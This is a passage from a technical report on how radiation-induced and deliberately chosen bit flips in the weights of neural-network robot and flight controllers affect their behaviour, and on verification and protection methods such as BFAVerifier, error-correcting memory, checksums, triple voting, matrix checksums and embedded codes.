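The researchers attribute the token policy's failure to small errors that add up over about 200 steps. Accumulation probably contributes, but the errors weren't very small. Three selected flips changed each command by an average of 0.105, more than half the typical command size of 0.169. Errors that large would make many tasks difficult even if they didn't add up.

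Sets of 300 random flips imitate radiation damage fairly realistically, because the large controller accumulates about 280 flips in a ten-hour flight without a reload. OpenVLA averaged 90% success over five such sets and never collapsed. But five sets without a collapse show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 45% of such sets cause one. For an aircraft controller to meet the catastrophic limit, that share would have to be below one in 100 million for each ten-hour flight, and an applicant would have to test about 300 million random sets without a collapse to show this.

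Random flips may also do slight harm that these samples are too small to reveal. With no faults, a version of OpenVLA completed 14 of 24 attempts at one task in SimplerEnv, a second simulated benchmark. With 300 random flips it completed 10 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten selected flips reduced its success to zero.

### Sixteen-bit weights and a real arm

Random flips were much more damaging when the direct policy used 16-bit floating-point weights (bfloat16). Ten or more flips produced outputs that were not numbers. That threshold is presumably approximate, because one random flip in 16 hits a weight's highest exponent bit, so ten flips have only about a 48% chance of hitting at least one such bit.

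A 7-billion-parameter network in this format has 112 billion bits. At the quiet polar rate for unprotected static RAM, it would have ten flips in about 11 minutes. In dynamic RAM with a hundredth of the upset rate, this would take about 18 hours. An output that is not a number is easy to detect, so a backup could take over immediately. Damage to an 8-bit network is harder to detect because the network still outputs valid numbers.

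Gao and colleagues also tested a π0.5 policy on a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without faults, 16 of 20 with 100 random changes to its weights, and none of 20 with 100 selected changes. They made these changes by writing in the values that the weights would have had after bit flips, rather than by flipping bits in the robot's memory.

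The result is good evidence that damaged weights can stop a real robot, but the comparison with random changes isn't quite fair. Of the 100 selected changes, 99 were in the layer that produces the commands, and 96 altered a sign bit. The random changes covered the whole network and all eight bit positions. So we can't tell from this test whether the robot failed because of the exact weights selected or because so many sign bits changed in one small layer. If the second explanation is right, a very large number of other sets of changes would be just as damaging.

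The damaging bits in the simulated policies were also concentrated in a few layers. The researchers ruled out flips in one early layer, which held 3.1% of the weights, and searched again. The robot then succeeded in 80% of trials with three selected flips, 83% with ten and 60% with 100. When they instead ruled out flips in a random 3.0% of the weights, the robot succeeded in 10% of trials with three flips.

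Protecting 5.3% of the direct policy's weights, in the early layer and the part that produces the commands, raised the number of flips needed to badly distort those commands from 3 to 100. The test did not measure whether the robot completed its task. For π0, protecting 14% of the part that generates movements did not work because the search found damaging flips elsewhere.

### How likely is radiation to hit the selected bits?

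Suppose that the large controller fails if three particular bits flip. In quiet polar flight, each unprotected bit flips 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour, so its chance of flipping in ten hours is 5 × 10⁻⁹. If flips are independent, the chance that all three occur is

(5 × 10⁻⁹)³ ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻²⁵ per flight

Even with a million such flights a day, the expected wait would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ years. An engineer could reasonably conclude that radiation will never hit this set of bits.

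But the search looked for a set of flips that causes failure, not for all of them. The total risk is the probability for one set multiplied by the number of damaging sets, which is unknown. The catastrophic limit allows a probability of 10⁻⁸ for a ten-hour flight, so the controller would exceed it with more than

10⁻⁸ / (1.25 × 10⁻²⁵) = 8 × 10¹⁶ damaging sets of three

That number is tiny compared with the roughly 3 × 10³¹ sets of three that 56 billion bits can form. The limit is reached if only one set in 370 trillion is damaging. Damaging sets can easily become that numerous. If each of the three bits could be replaced by any of 430,000 others with much the same effect, there would be 430,000³ damaging sets, or about 8 × 10¹⁶. Each group of 430,000 replacements would be less than 0.001% of the network's bits.

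Single damaging bits are a more serious concern than sets of three, because the chance of hitting one given bit is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, half the catastrophic limit. This makes the policy that failed on long tasks after one selected flip more relevant to radiation than the one that needed three. However, a failed task on a robot arm is not a catastrophe, and the search shows only that at least one such bit exists.

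The calculation also assumes that flips are independent, but one ion can corrupt a whole row of a memory chip. If the row holds weights from a sensitive layer, the probability of several damaging flips at once could be far higher. And the calculation doesn't apply to sabotage, the main concern of Gao and colleagues, because an attacker would not choose bits at random.

The driving study by Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and selected flips. Random tests can still be right about average damage, but the average doesn't show how many dangerous bits there are. Engineers need to know that number to meet a very low failure limit.

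### What BFAVerifier proves

A formal proof can provide an upper limit on the number of dangerous bits. BFAVerifier, the tool that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, developed for this purpose, checks statements of the following form:

for every input *x* in region *R*, and every allowed fault *f*, the damaged network's output *N_f*(*x*) meets the requirement

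The region might be all combinations of speed and pitch angle within certain ranges, and the requirement might be that the elevator command stays below 5 degrees. The tool covers faults that flip up to a set number of bits in one weight or bias, but not faults that flip bits in two parameters at once.

BFAVerifier analyses all the possible flips in one parameter together, which takes less time than the simplest method of analysing a separate damaged network for each flip. It lists the values that the flips could give the parameter, then finds the smallest range that contains the negative values and the smallest range that contains the non-negative ones. It keeps these ranges separate because a single range that includes both gives looser results.

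The tool then works through the network layer by layer, letting the inputs vary within the region and the parameter within its range. For each neuron, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the output as linear formulas in the values of earlier neurons, which it traces back to the inputs. If the bounds on the network's output meet the requirement, every flip in that range is safe.

If they don't, the bounds may be too loose, so the tool halves the parameter's range and tries again, until only single values are left. It then describes the problem for the parameters it still can't clear as a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record which flip occurred and whether each neuron is on or off. A solver looks for an input and a flip that together violate the requirement. If it finds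 them, engineers can test that counterexample. The network is safe if the solver proves that none exist.

The exact check can take extremely long. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Calculating bounds is much faster but may not give a definite answer.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose a tiny controller receives two sensor values, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, which put out zero when their input is negative:

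*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

command = *h*₁ + *w* × *h*₂

The command must stay between −3.5 and 3.5 degrees. The weight *w* is 0.5, which the computer stores as the 4-bit integer 2 with a scale factor of 0.25. One flip can change the integer to 3, 0, 6 or −6, so *w* becomes 0.75, 0, 1.5 or −1.5.

If *w* is −1.5, the command stays between −3 (when *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 2) and 2 (when *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 0).

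The other three values lie between 0 and 1.5. The command can't be negative, so only the upper limit matters. Both neurons can be on or off, and the tool replaces each one's bent curve with a straight line that is never below it:

*h*₁ ≤ (*a* + *b* + 2)/2

*h*₂ ≤ (*a* − *b* + 2)/2

With *w* at its highest value of 1.5, the command is at most

(*a* + *b* + 2)/2 + 1.5 × (*a* − *b* + 2)/2 = 1.25*a* − 0.25*b* + 2.5

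This is largest when *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, where it equals 4. That is above the limit of 3.5, so the first attempt fails. The tool divides the range into 0 to 0.75 and the single value 1.5. For the lower part, the same calculation gives a maximum of 2.75, which is safe. For 1.5, the bound is still 4.

The exact check settles the last case by bounding the command according to which neurons are on. If only the first is on, the command is *a* + *b*, which is at most 2. If only the second is on, it is 1.5(*a* − *b*), which is at most 3. If both are on, it is 2.5*a* − 0.5*b*, which is also at most 3. The true maximum is therefore 3 degrees, and no single flip in *w* can break the requirement.

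If the upper limit were 2.5 degrees and the lower limit stayed at −3.5, the solver would report a counterexample in which the flip changes *w* to 1.5, with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. The engineer would then know which bit to protect. The tool still has to repeat the process for every other weight and bias.

### Results for real networks

Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 4-bit and 8-bit parameters and allowed up to one, two or four flips in a parameter. Most of the networks classify images of handwritten digits, and the classification must stay correct for one image or for slightly altered versions of it. The others belong to ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of these has six layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,000 parameters.

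The first row of the table covers only 8-bit networks with one flip and unaltered images.

| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small digit networks | 8,300 to 52,500 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, three layers of 100 | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, five layers of 100 | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

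The paper's summary figures are a little too favourable. It lists all 360 checks of the 109,700-parameter network as solved, although 34 ran out of time. It also states that the tool verified that there were no damaging flips in any of the 2,160 checks of small digit networks. The tool did reach an answer in every check, but the answer was often that a damaging flip exists.

Calculating the bounds took half a minute to six minutes for the small digit networks, about six minutes for ACAS Xu, and typically 12 to 34 minutes on a graphics processor for the two largest networks in the table. The exact check had a one-hour limit. Extending the limit to four hours settled more of the remaining cases, mostly by proving them safe.

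BFAVerifier can calculate bounds for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which many small controllers use, but the exact check doesn't cover these functions. The bounds alone proved 311 of 360 cases for a digit network that used the hyperbolic tangent.

The ACAS Xu results are the most relevant to flight, and they are poor. One requirement is that the network advise a particular turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In most cases, the tool found a fault in one parameter that would change this advice for some position the requirement covers. Thirteen of the 14 proofs concerned the easier requirement that the network report no conflict when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers also chose cases that the undamaged networks passed, and used retrained networks because they could prove few of the requirements for the original ones.

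Even a failed check is useful, because the bounds clear most parameters individually. For one of the turn requirements, they cleared an average of 99.9%. This leaves about 13 parameters, or roughly 100 bits, that might be dangerous. In quiet polar flight without memory protection, those bits would flip at most

100 × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour

That is 50 times the catastrophic limit, pessimistically assuming that every wrong piece of advice is catastrophic. Without the proof, an engineer would have to assume that all 106,000 bits might be dangerous, which gives a rate about 1,000 times higher. Protecting the 13 parameters could reduce the risk further. The proof covers only one requirement and one range of situations, and it leaves out the scale factors.

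The small controller has about 5,100 parameters. If its weights are 8-bit integers, they take up about 41,000 bits, which is well within the tool's range. Checking one faulty parameter at a time is also nearly sufficient for this controller. The chance of two or more flips in a ten-hour flight is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If every pair of flips is catastrophic, this is twice the limit for catastrophic failures. Reloading the weights every hour lowers the chance to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the limit. An engineer could then prove what single faults do and accept the remaining risk from pairs.

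The tool is less suitable for 32-bit floating-point weights, because one flip can make the range of possible values enormous. Zhang and colleagues haven't tried it on networks with such weights, and suggest testing these networks or searching for damaging flips instead.

### Bounds when every weight changes slightly

An earlier type of proof covers small changes to many weights at once. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how far the weights can move before the network could make a particular error. Comparing this bound with their own, Zhang and colleagues note that it applies to one input at a time and allows every weight in a layer to change by up to the same amount.

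For a single output that is a weighted sum of its inputs, the reasoning is simple. If each weight changes by at most *ε*, then

change in output ≤ *ε* × (sum of the inputs' magnitudes)

With 64 inputs of average magnitude 0.5, their magnitudes sum to 32. If one step of an 8-bit weight is 0.004, rounding the weights to 8 bits moves each by at most half a step, or 0.002, so the output changes by at most 32 × 0.002 = 0.064. This is why Weng and colleagues connect their bound with quantisation.

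Flipping the top bit, by contrast, moves a single weight by 128 steps, or about 0.51. If that weight's input is 1, the output also changes by 0.51. But a bound that allows every weight to move this far gives a possible change of 16, which is too loose to be useful.

The same bound works much better for low bits. Flipping the lowest two bits of a weight changes it by at most three steps. A proof that the network tolerates a three-step change in every weight therefore covers any combination of flips in those bits, which make up a quarter of the bits in 8-bit weights. BFAVerifier covers the highest bits but only one parameter at a time, so engineers could use the two methods together.

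*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) analyses how changes in the weights affect the margin between the scores of two classes. The answer stays the same as long as the correct class keeps a positive margin over every other class. Besides checking a finished network, the theory can guide training, and the paper uses it to design a training method that makes networks more tolerant of weight changes.

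### Extending a bound to closed-loop control

All these proofs concern one pass through a network, but a controller can sometimes correct an error at the next step or make it worse. In a simple case, engineers can extend the bound themselves. Take the pitch controller with a gain of 0.2, and suppose a proof shows that a weight fault changes its correction by at most *δ* degrees in every state within a certain region. Then

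size of next error ≤ 0.8 × size of current error + *δ*

and the error eventually settles within *δ*/0.2, or 5*δ*, just as it does under a steady push. The argument works only if the aircraft stays within the region covered by the proof and responds as the model predicts. A real aircraft has delays, several connected motions and changing speed, so the calculation is much harder.

Gao and colleagues derive a related bound for flow-matching policies. These refine a movement in steps, and an error made in an early step may shrink in later ones. If the refinement pulls nearby results together at a rate *μ*, it reduces the effect of a weight change by a factor of

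*C*(*μ*) = (1 − e^(−*μ*))/*μ*

For *μ* = 2, the factor is 0.43. The number of flips needed to change the movement by an amount *D* is then at least

*K* ≥ *D* / (*L* × *b* × *C*(*μ*))

where *b* is the largest change that one flip can make to a weight, and *L* is the greatest sensitivity of the refinement to any block of weights.

The formula could help explain why flow-matching policies needed more flips, but the researchers did not show that their networks meet the condition on *μ*. The formula is also a first-order approximation, so it is reliable only for small changes, and the change from a top-bit flip may not be small. Gao and colleagues note that the bound does not certify how a robot behaves in closed loop.

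### The distance to networks with billions of weights

The largest network that BFAVerifier checked in full has about 130,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to networks with up to 6.1 million, but only to a random sample of the parameters. In the largest network, they sampled about 1,100 parameters, or 0.02% of the total. Such a sample provides some evidence about typical parameters but can miss a rare dangerous one, just as random flips can.

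A controller with 7 billion parameters is about 54,000 times as large as the network that the tool checked in full. The tool analyses each parameter separately, and each analysis takes longer in a larger network. If the time for one analysis grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the total time grows with the square of that number, which here means an increase of about 3 billion times. A 20-minute calculation for a single input region would then take over 100,000 years on one graphics processor.

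Some obstacles would remain even with faster computers. The bounds tend to loosen as they pass through more layers, so deeper networks would need the exact check in more cases. BFAVerifier was also built for simple feed-forward networks, while large robot policies contain attention layers and normalisation, which multiply or divide changing values by one another.

The assumption that only one parameter is faulty also fails, because the large controller in unprotected static RAM has a flip about every two minutes. The 130,000-parameter network has 8.4 billion pairs of parameters to cover, and Zhang and colleagues leave grouping them efficiently to future work.

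## Protecting the weights and the arithmetic

Engineers normally freeze a network's weights before deployment, so each stored bit has one correct value for the whole flight. This makes weight faults much easier to detect than to analyse, because a computer can compare the weights with a trusted copy, or with check bits calculated from that copy, even though nobody knows what the individual weights do.

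Check bits can reveal a fault in the weights only if they were calculated before the fault occurred. If the computer calculates them at start-up, after a bit flip in flash memory has damaged the weights, every later check will pass even though the weights are wrong. Engineers can avoid this by calculating the check bits when training ends and delivering them with the weights.

### Repairing one flip and detecting two

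The two-neuron controller in the previous section stored a weight as the 4-bit integer 2, or 0010 in binary. A Hamming code, the basis of most error-correcting memory, puts these four bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, each set so that the group of bits it checks, including itself, has an even number of 1s.

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
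|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Position 8 makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. The memory therefore stores 01010101.

Suppose a particle flips position 3, the sign bit of the weight. The word becomes 01110101 and the weight becomes −6. Groups 1 and 2 now each have an odd number of 1s, while group 4 still has an even number. Adding the numbers of the failed groups gives 1 + 2 = 3, the position of the flip, and the hardware flips that bit back.

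If position 5 flips as well, groups 2 and 4 fail and point to position 6, even though the bit there is correct. But the word now has six 1s. One flip would have made the total odd, so the even total shows that two bits are wrong. The hardware can't identify which two, so it reports an error and changes nothing.

Three flips can defeat the code. If positions 3, 5 and 6 all flip, each group is even again and only the total is odd, as if position 8 alone had flipped. The hardware then flips position 8, leaves the three errors in place, and passes on the weight as −4.

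Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. In a 64-bit word, seven check bits can locate a flip and an eighth records the parity of the whole word, so the word grows by 12.5% to 72 bits. For the large controller, with 7 billion 8-bit weights, this adds 0.875 gigabytes to the original 7. Server memory usually stores the check bits on an extra chip and reads them in parallel with the data, which adds little delay. If the check bits share the ordinary memory, the computer reads up to 12.5% more data.

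A good memory system also counts the errors it corrects. The Cassini spacecraft, launched in 1997, reported about 280 single-bit errors a day from its data recorders, and more than four times as many on one day during a solar storm. DDR5 memory chips contain an internal error-correcting code, but it doesn't report its corrections or protect bits on their way to the processor.

### Scrubbing and multiple-bit upsets

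Scrubbing repairs single flips before a second flip hits the same word. If the memory has *W* words, each with λ flips an hour, and *T* hours pass between scrubs, then

expected words with two independent flips ≈ *W* × (λ*T*)² / 2

For the large controller, which has 875 million words, this gives the 0.00006 calculated earlier for a ten-hour flight. Scrubbing every hour reduces the total for the flight to a tenth of that. One scrub takes about 0.08 seconds at a reading speed of 100 gigabytes a second, which is a negligible part of each hour.

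The benefit is also small, because scrubbing does not prevent the 0.06 errors per flight expected from single particles that flip two bits in one word. Even at the peak of the 1956 storm, about 0.6 words would have two independent flips after an hour without scrubbing, and nearly six would have two flips from one particle.

Interleaving, which assigns neighbouring cells to different words, helps more because a particle that upsets two adjacent cells then causes one repairable flip in each of two words. A larger group of errors, such as a corrupted row, can still put several flips in one word.

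The memory's code also doesn't cover weights in on-chip buffers and registers, or the arithmetic.

### Checksums and three copies

A checksum is a short number that the computer calculates from a block of data and compares with a stored value. The simplest checksum is a sum. For weights of 2, 5, −3 and 1, the sum is 5. If the 2 becomes −6, the sum becomes −3 and no longer matches the stored value. But if the 2 becomes 6 and the 5 becomes 1, the sum is still 5, so the check misses both errors.

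Cyclic redundancy checks avoid most such coincidences. They treat the block as one long binary number and store the remainder from a special kind of division. A 32-bit check detects any damage confined to 32 consecutive bits and misses about one in 4 billion random patterns of damage. For the large controller, one check for every 4,096 bytes takes up about 7 megabytes, or 0.1% of its memory.

A checksum can't repair a damaged block, so the computer has to reload the block from flash. This takes well under a millisecond, whereas reloading the whole network at 2 gigabytes a second would take 3.5 seconds, which could be too long near the ground.

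The timing of the check matters as much as its strength. If the controller checks its weights once a minute, it may use a wrong weight for up to a minute. It could instead check the weights as it reads them on each pass and hold back the command until the check is complete. At 100 gigabytes a second, reading all 7 gigabytes takes 0.07 seconds, within the 0.13 seconds that the FAA's criterion for latent failures allowed in the earlier example. The small controller can check all 20 kilobytes in about 20 microseconds, or 0.2% of a 10-millisecond control cycle.

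Voting uses far more memory but repairs faults immediately. The computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value of each bit, so 0010, 1010 and 0010 give 0010. Any amount of damage to one copy is harmless if the other two agree. The copies should be on separate chips, so that one particle can't damage two of them.

Suppose the large controller keeps three copies of its weights, takes a majority vote on every read, and repairs damaged copies every minute. In quiet polar flight, two copies would have an error in the same bit about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. That is below the limit for catastrophic failures even if every such error were catastrophic. But the three copies occupy 21 gigabytes and take 0.21 seconds to read, so the controller could make fewer than five passes a second instead of 14. For the small controller, two extra copies take only 40 kilobytes.

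Combining error-correcting memory with checksums would protect the large controller's weights with less overhead. The error-correcting code repairs single flips immediately, and the checksum catches nearly all the larger errors that the code misses or wrongly repairs. Together they add less than 13% to the memory, but neither protects the later multiplication by those weights.

### Checking a matrix product

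Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and row and column sums can verify it. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham described this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, in 1984.

Each entry in the product of a weight matrix and an input matrix combines one row of weights with one column of inputs. If the weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the lower left entry is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43.

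| Product | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 72 | |

The computer can also find these sums without using the product. The columns of the weight matrix add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by the inputs gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The rows of the input matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the weights by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

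If a fault turns the 43 into 59, the sums of the first column and the second row are each 16 too high. The error must be where they cross, so the computer subtracts 16 there. Two errors of 16 on either diagonal would make every row and column sum 16 too high, so the computer would detect the fault but couldn't locate it. This matters because beam tests produced whole blocks of wrong values. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) proposes a code for error patterns that existing schemes can't correct.

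Versions that need less computation only detect errors. *ReaLM* (2025) describes checks that use sums on one side of the product, and checks that compare a single total for the whole matrix, which is 134 in this example. A controller that processes one set of sensor readings at a time multiplies its weights by a single column, so the column sum is the only useful check.

Because the weights are constant, engineers can calculate the column sums from the trusted weights before the flight, so the check also catches weight faults. If the 3 in the weight matrix becomes a 7, the product's columns add up to 82 and 96 instead of 62 and 72. If the computer calculated the sums from the damaged weights, they would match the wrong product and the check would miss the fault. Even with trusted sums, the check misses a damaged weight while its input is zero, but the weight then has no effect on the product.

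### The rounding problem

In floating point, the sum of a column's stored entries rarely matches the separately calculated sum exactly, because the two are rounded differently. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, and between 256 and 512, only even ones. Suppose the true entries of a column are 129.4 and 130.4. They are stored as 129 and 130, which add up to 259. The separately calculated sum is 259.8, which is rounded to 260. The two sums differ by 1 without any fault, and flipping the lowest bit of either stored entry would also change their sum by 1.

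Engineers therefore need a threshold. A lower one catches smaller errors but raises more false alarms. A controller that ran ten passes a second with 200 matrix products in each would make 7.2 million checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would interrupt it about seven times an hour.

*V-ABFT* (2026) notes that the relative rounding error is 65,536 times larger in bfloat16 (2⁻⁸) than in 32-bit numbers (2⁻²⁴). It sets the threshold from the variance of the data and models the difference between the two results directly. On Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the check added an average of 11.98% to the running time. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) measures a bound on false alarms for one-sided checks in bfloat16 and considers which faults the checks miss.

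Integer arithmetic avoids the problem. If the weights and inputs are 8-bit integers and the chip adds their products in 32 bits, both routes give exactly the same sum, so any difference indicates a fault. This is a good reason to use quantised weights in a safety-critical controller. Another is that each flip can do less damage.

*ReaLM* argues that exact comparison ignores a network's tolerance of small errors and spends time on needless recomputation. It collects statistics on the errors and tries to skip recoveries that the network doesn't need. That makes sense for a chatbot, but in a flight controller it would replace a well-defined check with a test-based judgement about which errors are harmless.

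The sums also don't cover the other operations in a network, such as activation functions and normalisation. A controller can check those by running the whole computation twice and comparing the results. This catches a transient fault in either run but doubles the arithmetic. Both runs give the same wrong answer if they use the same damaged weight, and may do so if they use the same defective core, so the second run should use a different core and a separately stored copy of the weights.

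### Keeping values in their normal range

Range supervision is specific to neural networks and relies on the finding that the most damaging flips in floating-point networks usually produce enormous values. Before deployment, engineers record each layer's highest and lowest outputs on a large set of inputs. During use, the controller checks each output against these bounds.

Geissler and colleagues took their bounds from 143,000 training images and confirmed that the undamaged networks stayed within them on the test images. In 100,000 trials with one weight fault each, the check caught 99.7% of the faults that made ResNet-50 misclassify an image. About five faults in 100,000 caused a misclassification without triggering the check. If every misclassification were catastrophic, that rate would be four times the small controller's limit of one catastrophic flip in 80,000. The estimate is rough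 because it depends on so few events.

The controller also has to replace the bad value. Ranger, an earlier method, sets it to the nearest bound. Clipper sets it to zero, and Backflip estimates which bit flipped and chooses a replacement accordingly. In a harsher test, with ten flips only in the sign and exponent bits of the weights, the unprotected networks got at least half of their classifications wrong. Clipper and Backflip reduced the error rate to about 1% or less. Ranger did much worse in two of the three networks, probably because a bad value set to the upper bound is still a strong false signal.

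Later work supports the basic idea. Xie and colleagues used a similar check on their Minecraft planner, which then completed most of the tasks it had failed without protection. *RangeGuard* (2026) applies approximate error correction to blocks of eight 32-bit numbers and limits the remaining error. But 8-bit weights can't become enormous, so range supervision has much less to catch in a quantised network. It also can't catch a wrong value inside the normal range, and such a value might produce a plausible but wrong elevator command.

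For a flight controller, bounds from recorded data are also risky because an aircraft recovering from a severe upset may produce larger values than any in the training data. The check would then change correct values during the recovery. Engineers could instead use bounds formally proven to hold for every input in the approved range. Those bounds would be looser, so the check would miss more faults, but it would never change a correct value for an input in that range.

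### Training with injected errors

*BERRY* trains the network to be more tolerant of bit flips. At each training step, it computes two weight updates, one using the correct weights and one using weights with randomly flipped bits, and combines them so that the network is trained to perform well in both cases.

The test network had 1.1 megabytes of 8-bit parameters and flew a simulated drone past obstacles to a destination. Each result is an average over 500 random sets of flipped bits.

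| Bits flipped | Success with ordinary training | Success with BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33.0% | 74.8% |

The improvement is large and requires no extra memory or computation during flight. It also held when the error patterns came from real chips, including one with faults lined up in columns. The purpose was to save energy. A processor running at lower voltage produces less heat and needs a lighter heat sink, so the drone flies faster and uses up to 15.62% less energy per flight.

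Against radiation, the benefit of error-aware training is probably too small to measure. Even the 0.01% row represents about 880 flips, while radiation would cause 0.004 flips an hour in this network during quiet polar flight. If damage is proportional to the number of flips, a single flip would ruin about one ordinary flight in 20,000, whereas the undamaged drone already fails about one flight in nine. Error-aware training could also make the average flip less harmful but leave a few bits where a flip is catastrophic.

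Low-voltage faults also stay in the same memory cells, so reloading the weights doesn't remove them. *BERRY* says that standard error-correcting codes may fail because one word can contain several faulty bits. It also says that redundant computation can't help because the faults are permanent, but that is too strong, since the faulty cells differ from chip to chip. A majority vote among three chips, each with 0.1% of bits wrong, would leave only about three wrong bits per million, though running three chips would use more energy than the lower voltage saved.

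### Check bits hidden in the weights

An embedded code stores its check bits inside the network, in low-order weight bits that hardly affect the output, so it needs no extra memory. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, first flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measure the loss of accuracy. They then protect the highest three or four bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers and store the check bits in the less sensitive layers, called carriers. In the stronger version, each group of 48 protected bits has 88 check bits, which can repair up to 12 flips.

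The main example is ResNet-18, an image classifier with an undamaged accuracy of 95.1%.

| Where the flips occurred | Bit error rate | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected layers only (24.8% of weights) | 6% | 15.0% | 95.0% |
| Carriers as well (19% of weights protected) | 6% | 10.3% | 93.9% |
| Carriers as well (19% of weights protected) | 12% | 10.8% | 89.3% |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because no bits were flipped in the carriers. Flips were confined to 24.8% of the weights, so a 6% flip rate there corrupted only about 1.5% of the network's bits. The other two rows are more relevant because radiation would hit the carriers too.

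The 12% result is hard to explain. On average, 16 of the 136 bits in each group and its check bits would flip, more than the code can repair. Rahaman and colleagues credit a secret shuffling of the check bits, without which accuracy was 78.8%. But independent random flips are already spread evenly, so shuffling shouldn't matter. Perhaps fewer of the check bits were wrong than the stated rate implies.

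Protecting more weights can also reduce accuracy. Protecting 56.5% of them lowered accuracy at the 6% error rate to 79.1%, because the carriers no longer had room for all the check bits and some went into layers that were exposed to faults. A similar overflow affected Qwen2.5-7B, a language model about the size of the large controller. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at a 6% error rate.

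Earlier embedded codes did much worse in a test with clustered errors at the same rate. Weight nulling (2017) kept 1% of the original accuracy on average, a parity method (2021) kept 6%, and a 2022 method kept 58%. The best version of E3-CODE (2026) kept 94%, and SANAI kept 97%. The SANAI figure is only loosely comparable because its tests used different trained networks.

SANAI's simpler hardware check may be more useful for radiation, because an error rate of 6% is 12 million times that of the large controller after ten hours of quiet polar flight. The check puts 14 check bits in the lowest bits of every 16 weights and detects any pattern of up to four flips among the 126 bits it covers. In a simulated chip design, it added 0.41% to the circuit area and no delay. Storing the same kind of code separately from the weights would need 10.94% more memory, or about 0.77 gigabytes for the large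 controller.

The hardware check raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software. Rahaman and colleagues rejected a version that corrected errors itself, partly because it miscorrected 44% to 47% of blocks with more flips than it could handle. A controller could respond to the alarm by reloading the block. Hiding check bits in the weights changes them, so engineers would still have to repeat their tests on the modified network.

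### What each method guarantees

The guarantees below hold only if the checking circuits work and the trusted data are correct. Costs are for 7 billion 8-bit weights.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs one flip per word and detects two | 0.875 GB | Some larger errors, and faults after the weight is read |
| Checksums with reload | Detects defined patterns of damage in stored weights | About 7 MB, plus reading time | Faults between checks |
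| Voting among three copies | Repairs any damage to one copy | 14 GB and three times the reading | Matching errors in two copies |
| Row and column sums | Detect any single wrong entry larger than the rounding threshold | 12% more time in one measurement | Small or cancelling errors, and other operations |
| Duplicated computation | Detects any fault that changes one of the two results | Twice the arithmetic | Faults common to both runs |
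| Range supervision | Keeps layer outputs within set bounds | Extra checks in each layer | Wrong values within the bounds |
| SANAI's main code | Repairs up to 12 flips per group in selected layers | No extra memory | Flips in other layers and in lower bits |
| Training with injected errors | None, only better average behaviour | Longer training | Any flip that the network still doesn't tolerate |

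Only guarantees about a defined class of faults fit easily into a fault tree. An engineer can measure how often a particle flips two bits in a word, and that rate doesn't change when somebody retrains the network. Range supervision guarantees that values stay within bounds, but an engineer needs to know how often a value inside those bounds leads to a dangerous command, and finding that out requires tests or a proof for that particular network.

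### Protecting only the important weights

Protecting only the important weights appeals to designers because most bit flips do little harm. But designers usually identify those weights through tests, which can miss some.

Rahaman and colleagues attacked Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, by flipping ten sign bits. When they chose which layers to protect by the size of their weights, they missed the small layer under attack, and the model did no better than guessing. A ranking that also used the weights' effect on the model's error included that layer, and the code repaired all the damage. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this second ranking missed the attacked layer when they protected 10% or 20% of the weights, but included it at 30%. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues protected some layers of a robot policy, the search found damaging flips elsewhere.

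These were deliberate attacks, and a random particle is very unlikely to hit the same ten bits. But tests with random flips can also miss an important weight. Suppose flipping any of the eight bits in one super weight would ruin the network, but the rest of its layer is insensitive to flips. Flipping 2% of the layer's bits at random would leave the super weight intact in about 85% of trials. An engineer who ran only a few trials could easily classify the layer as unimportant.

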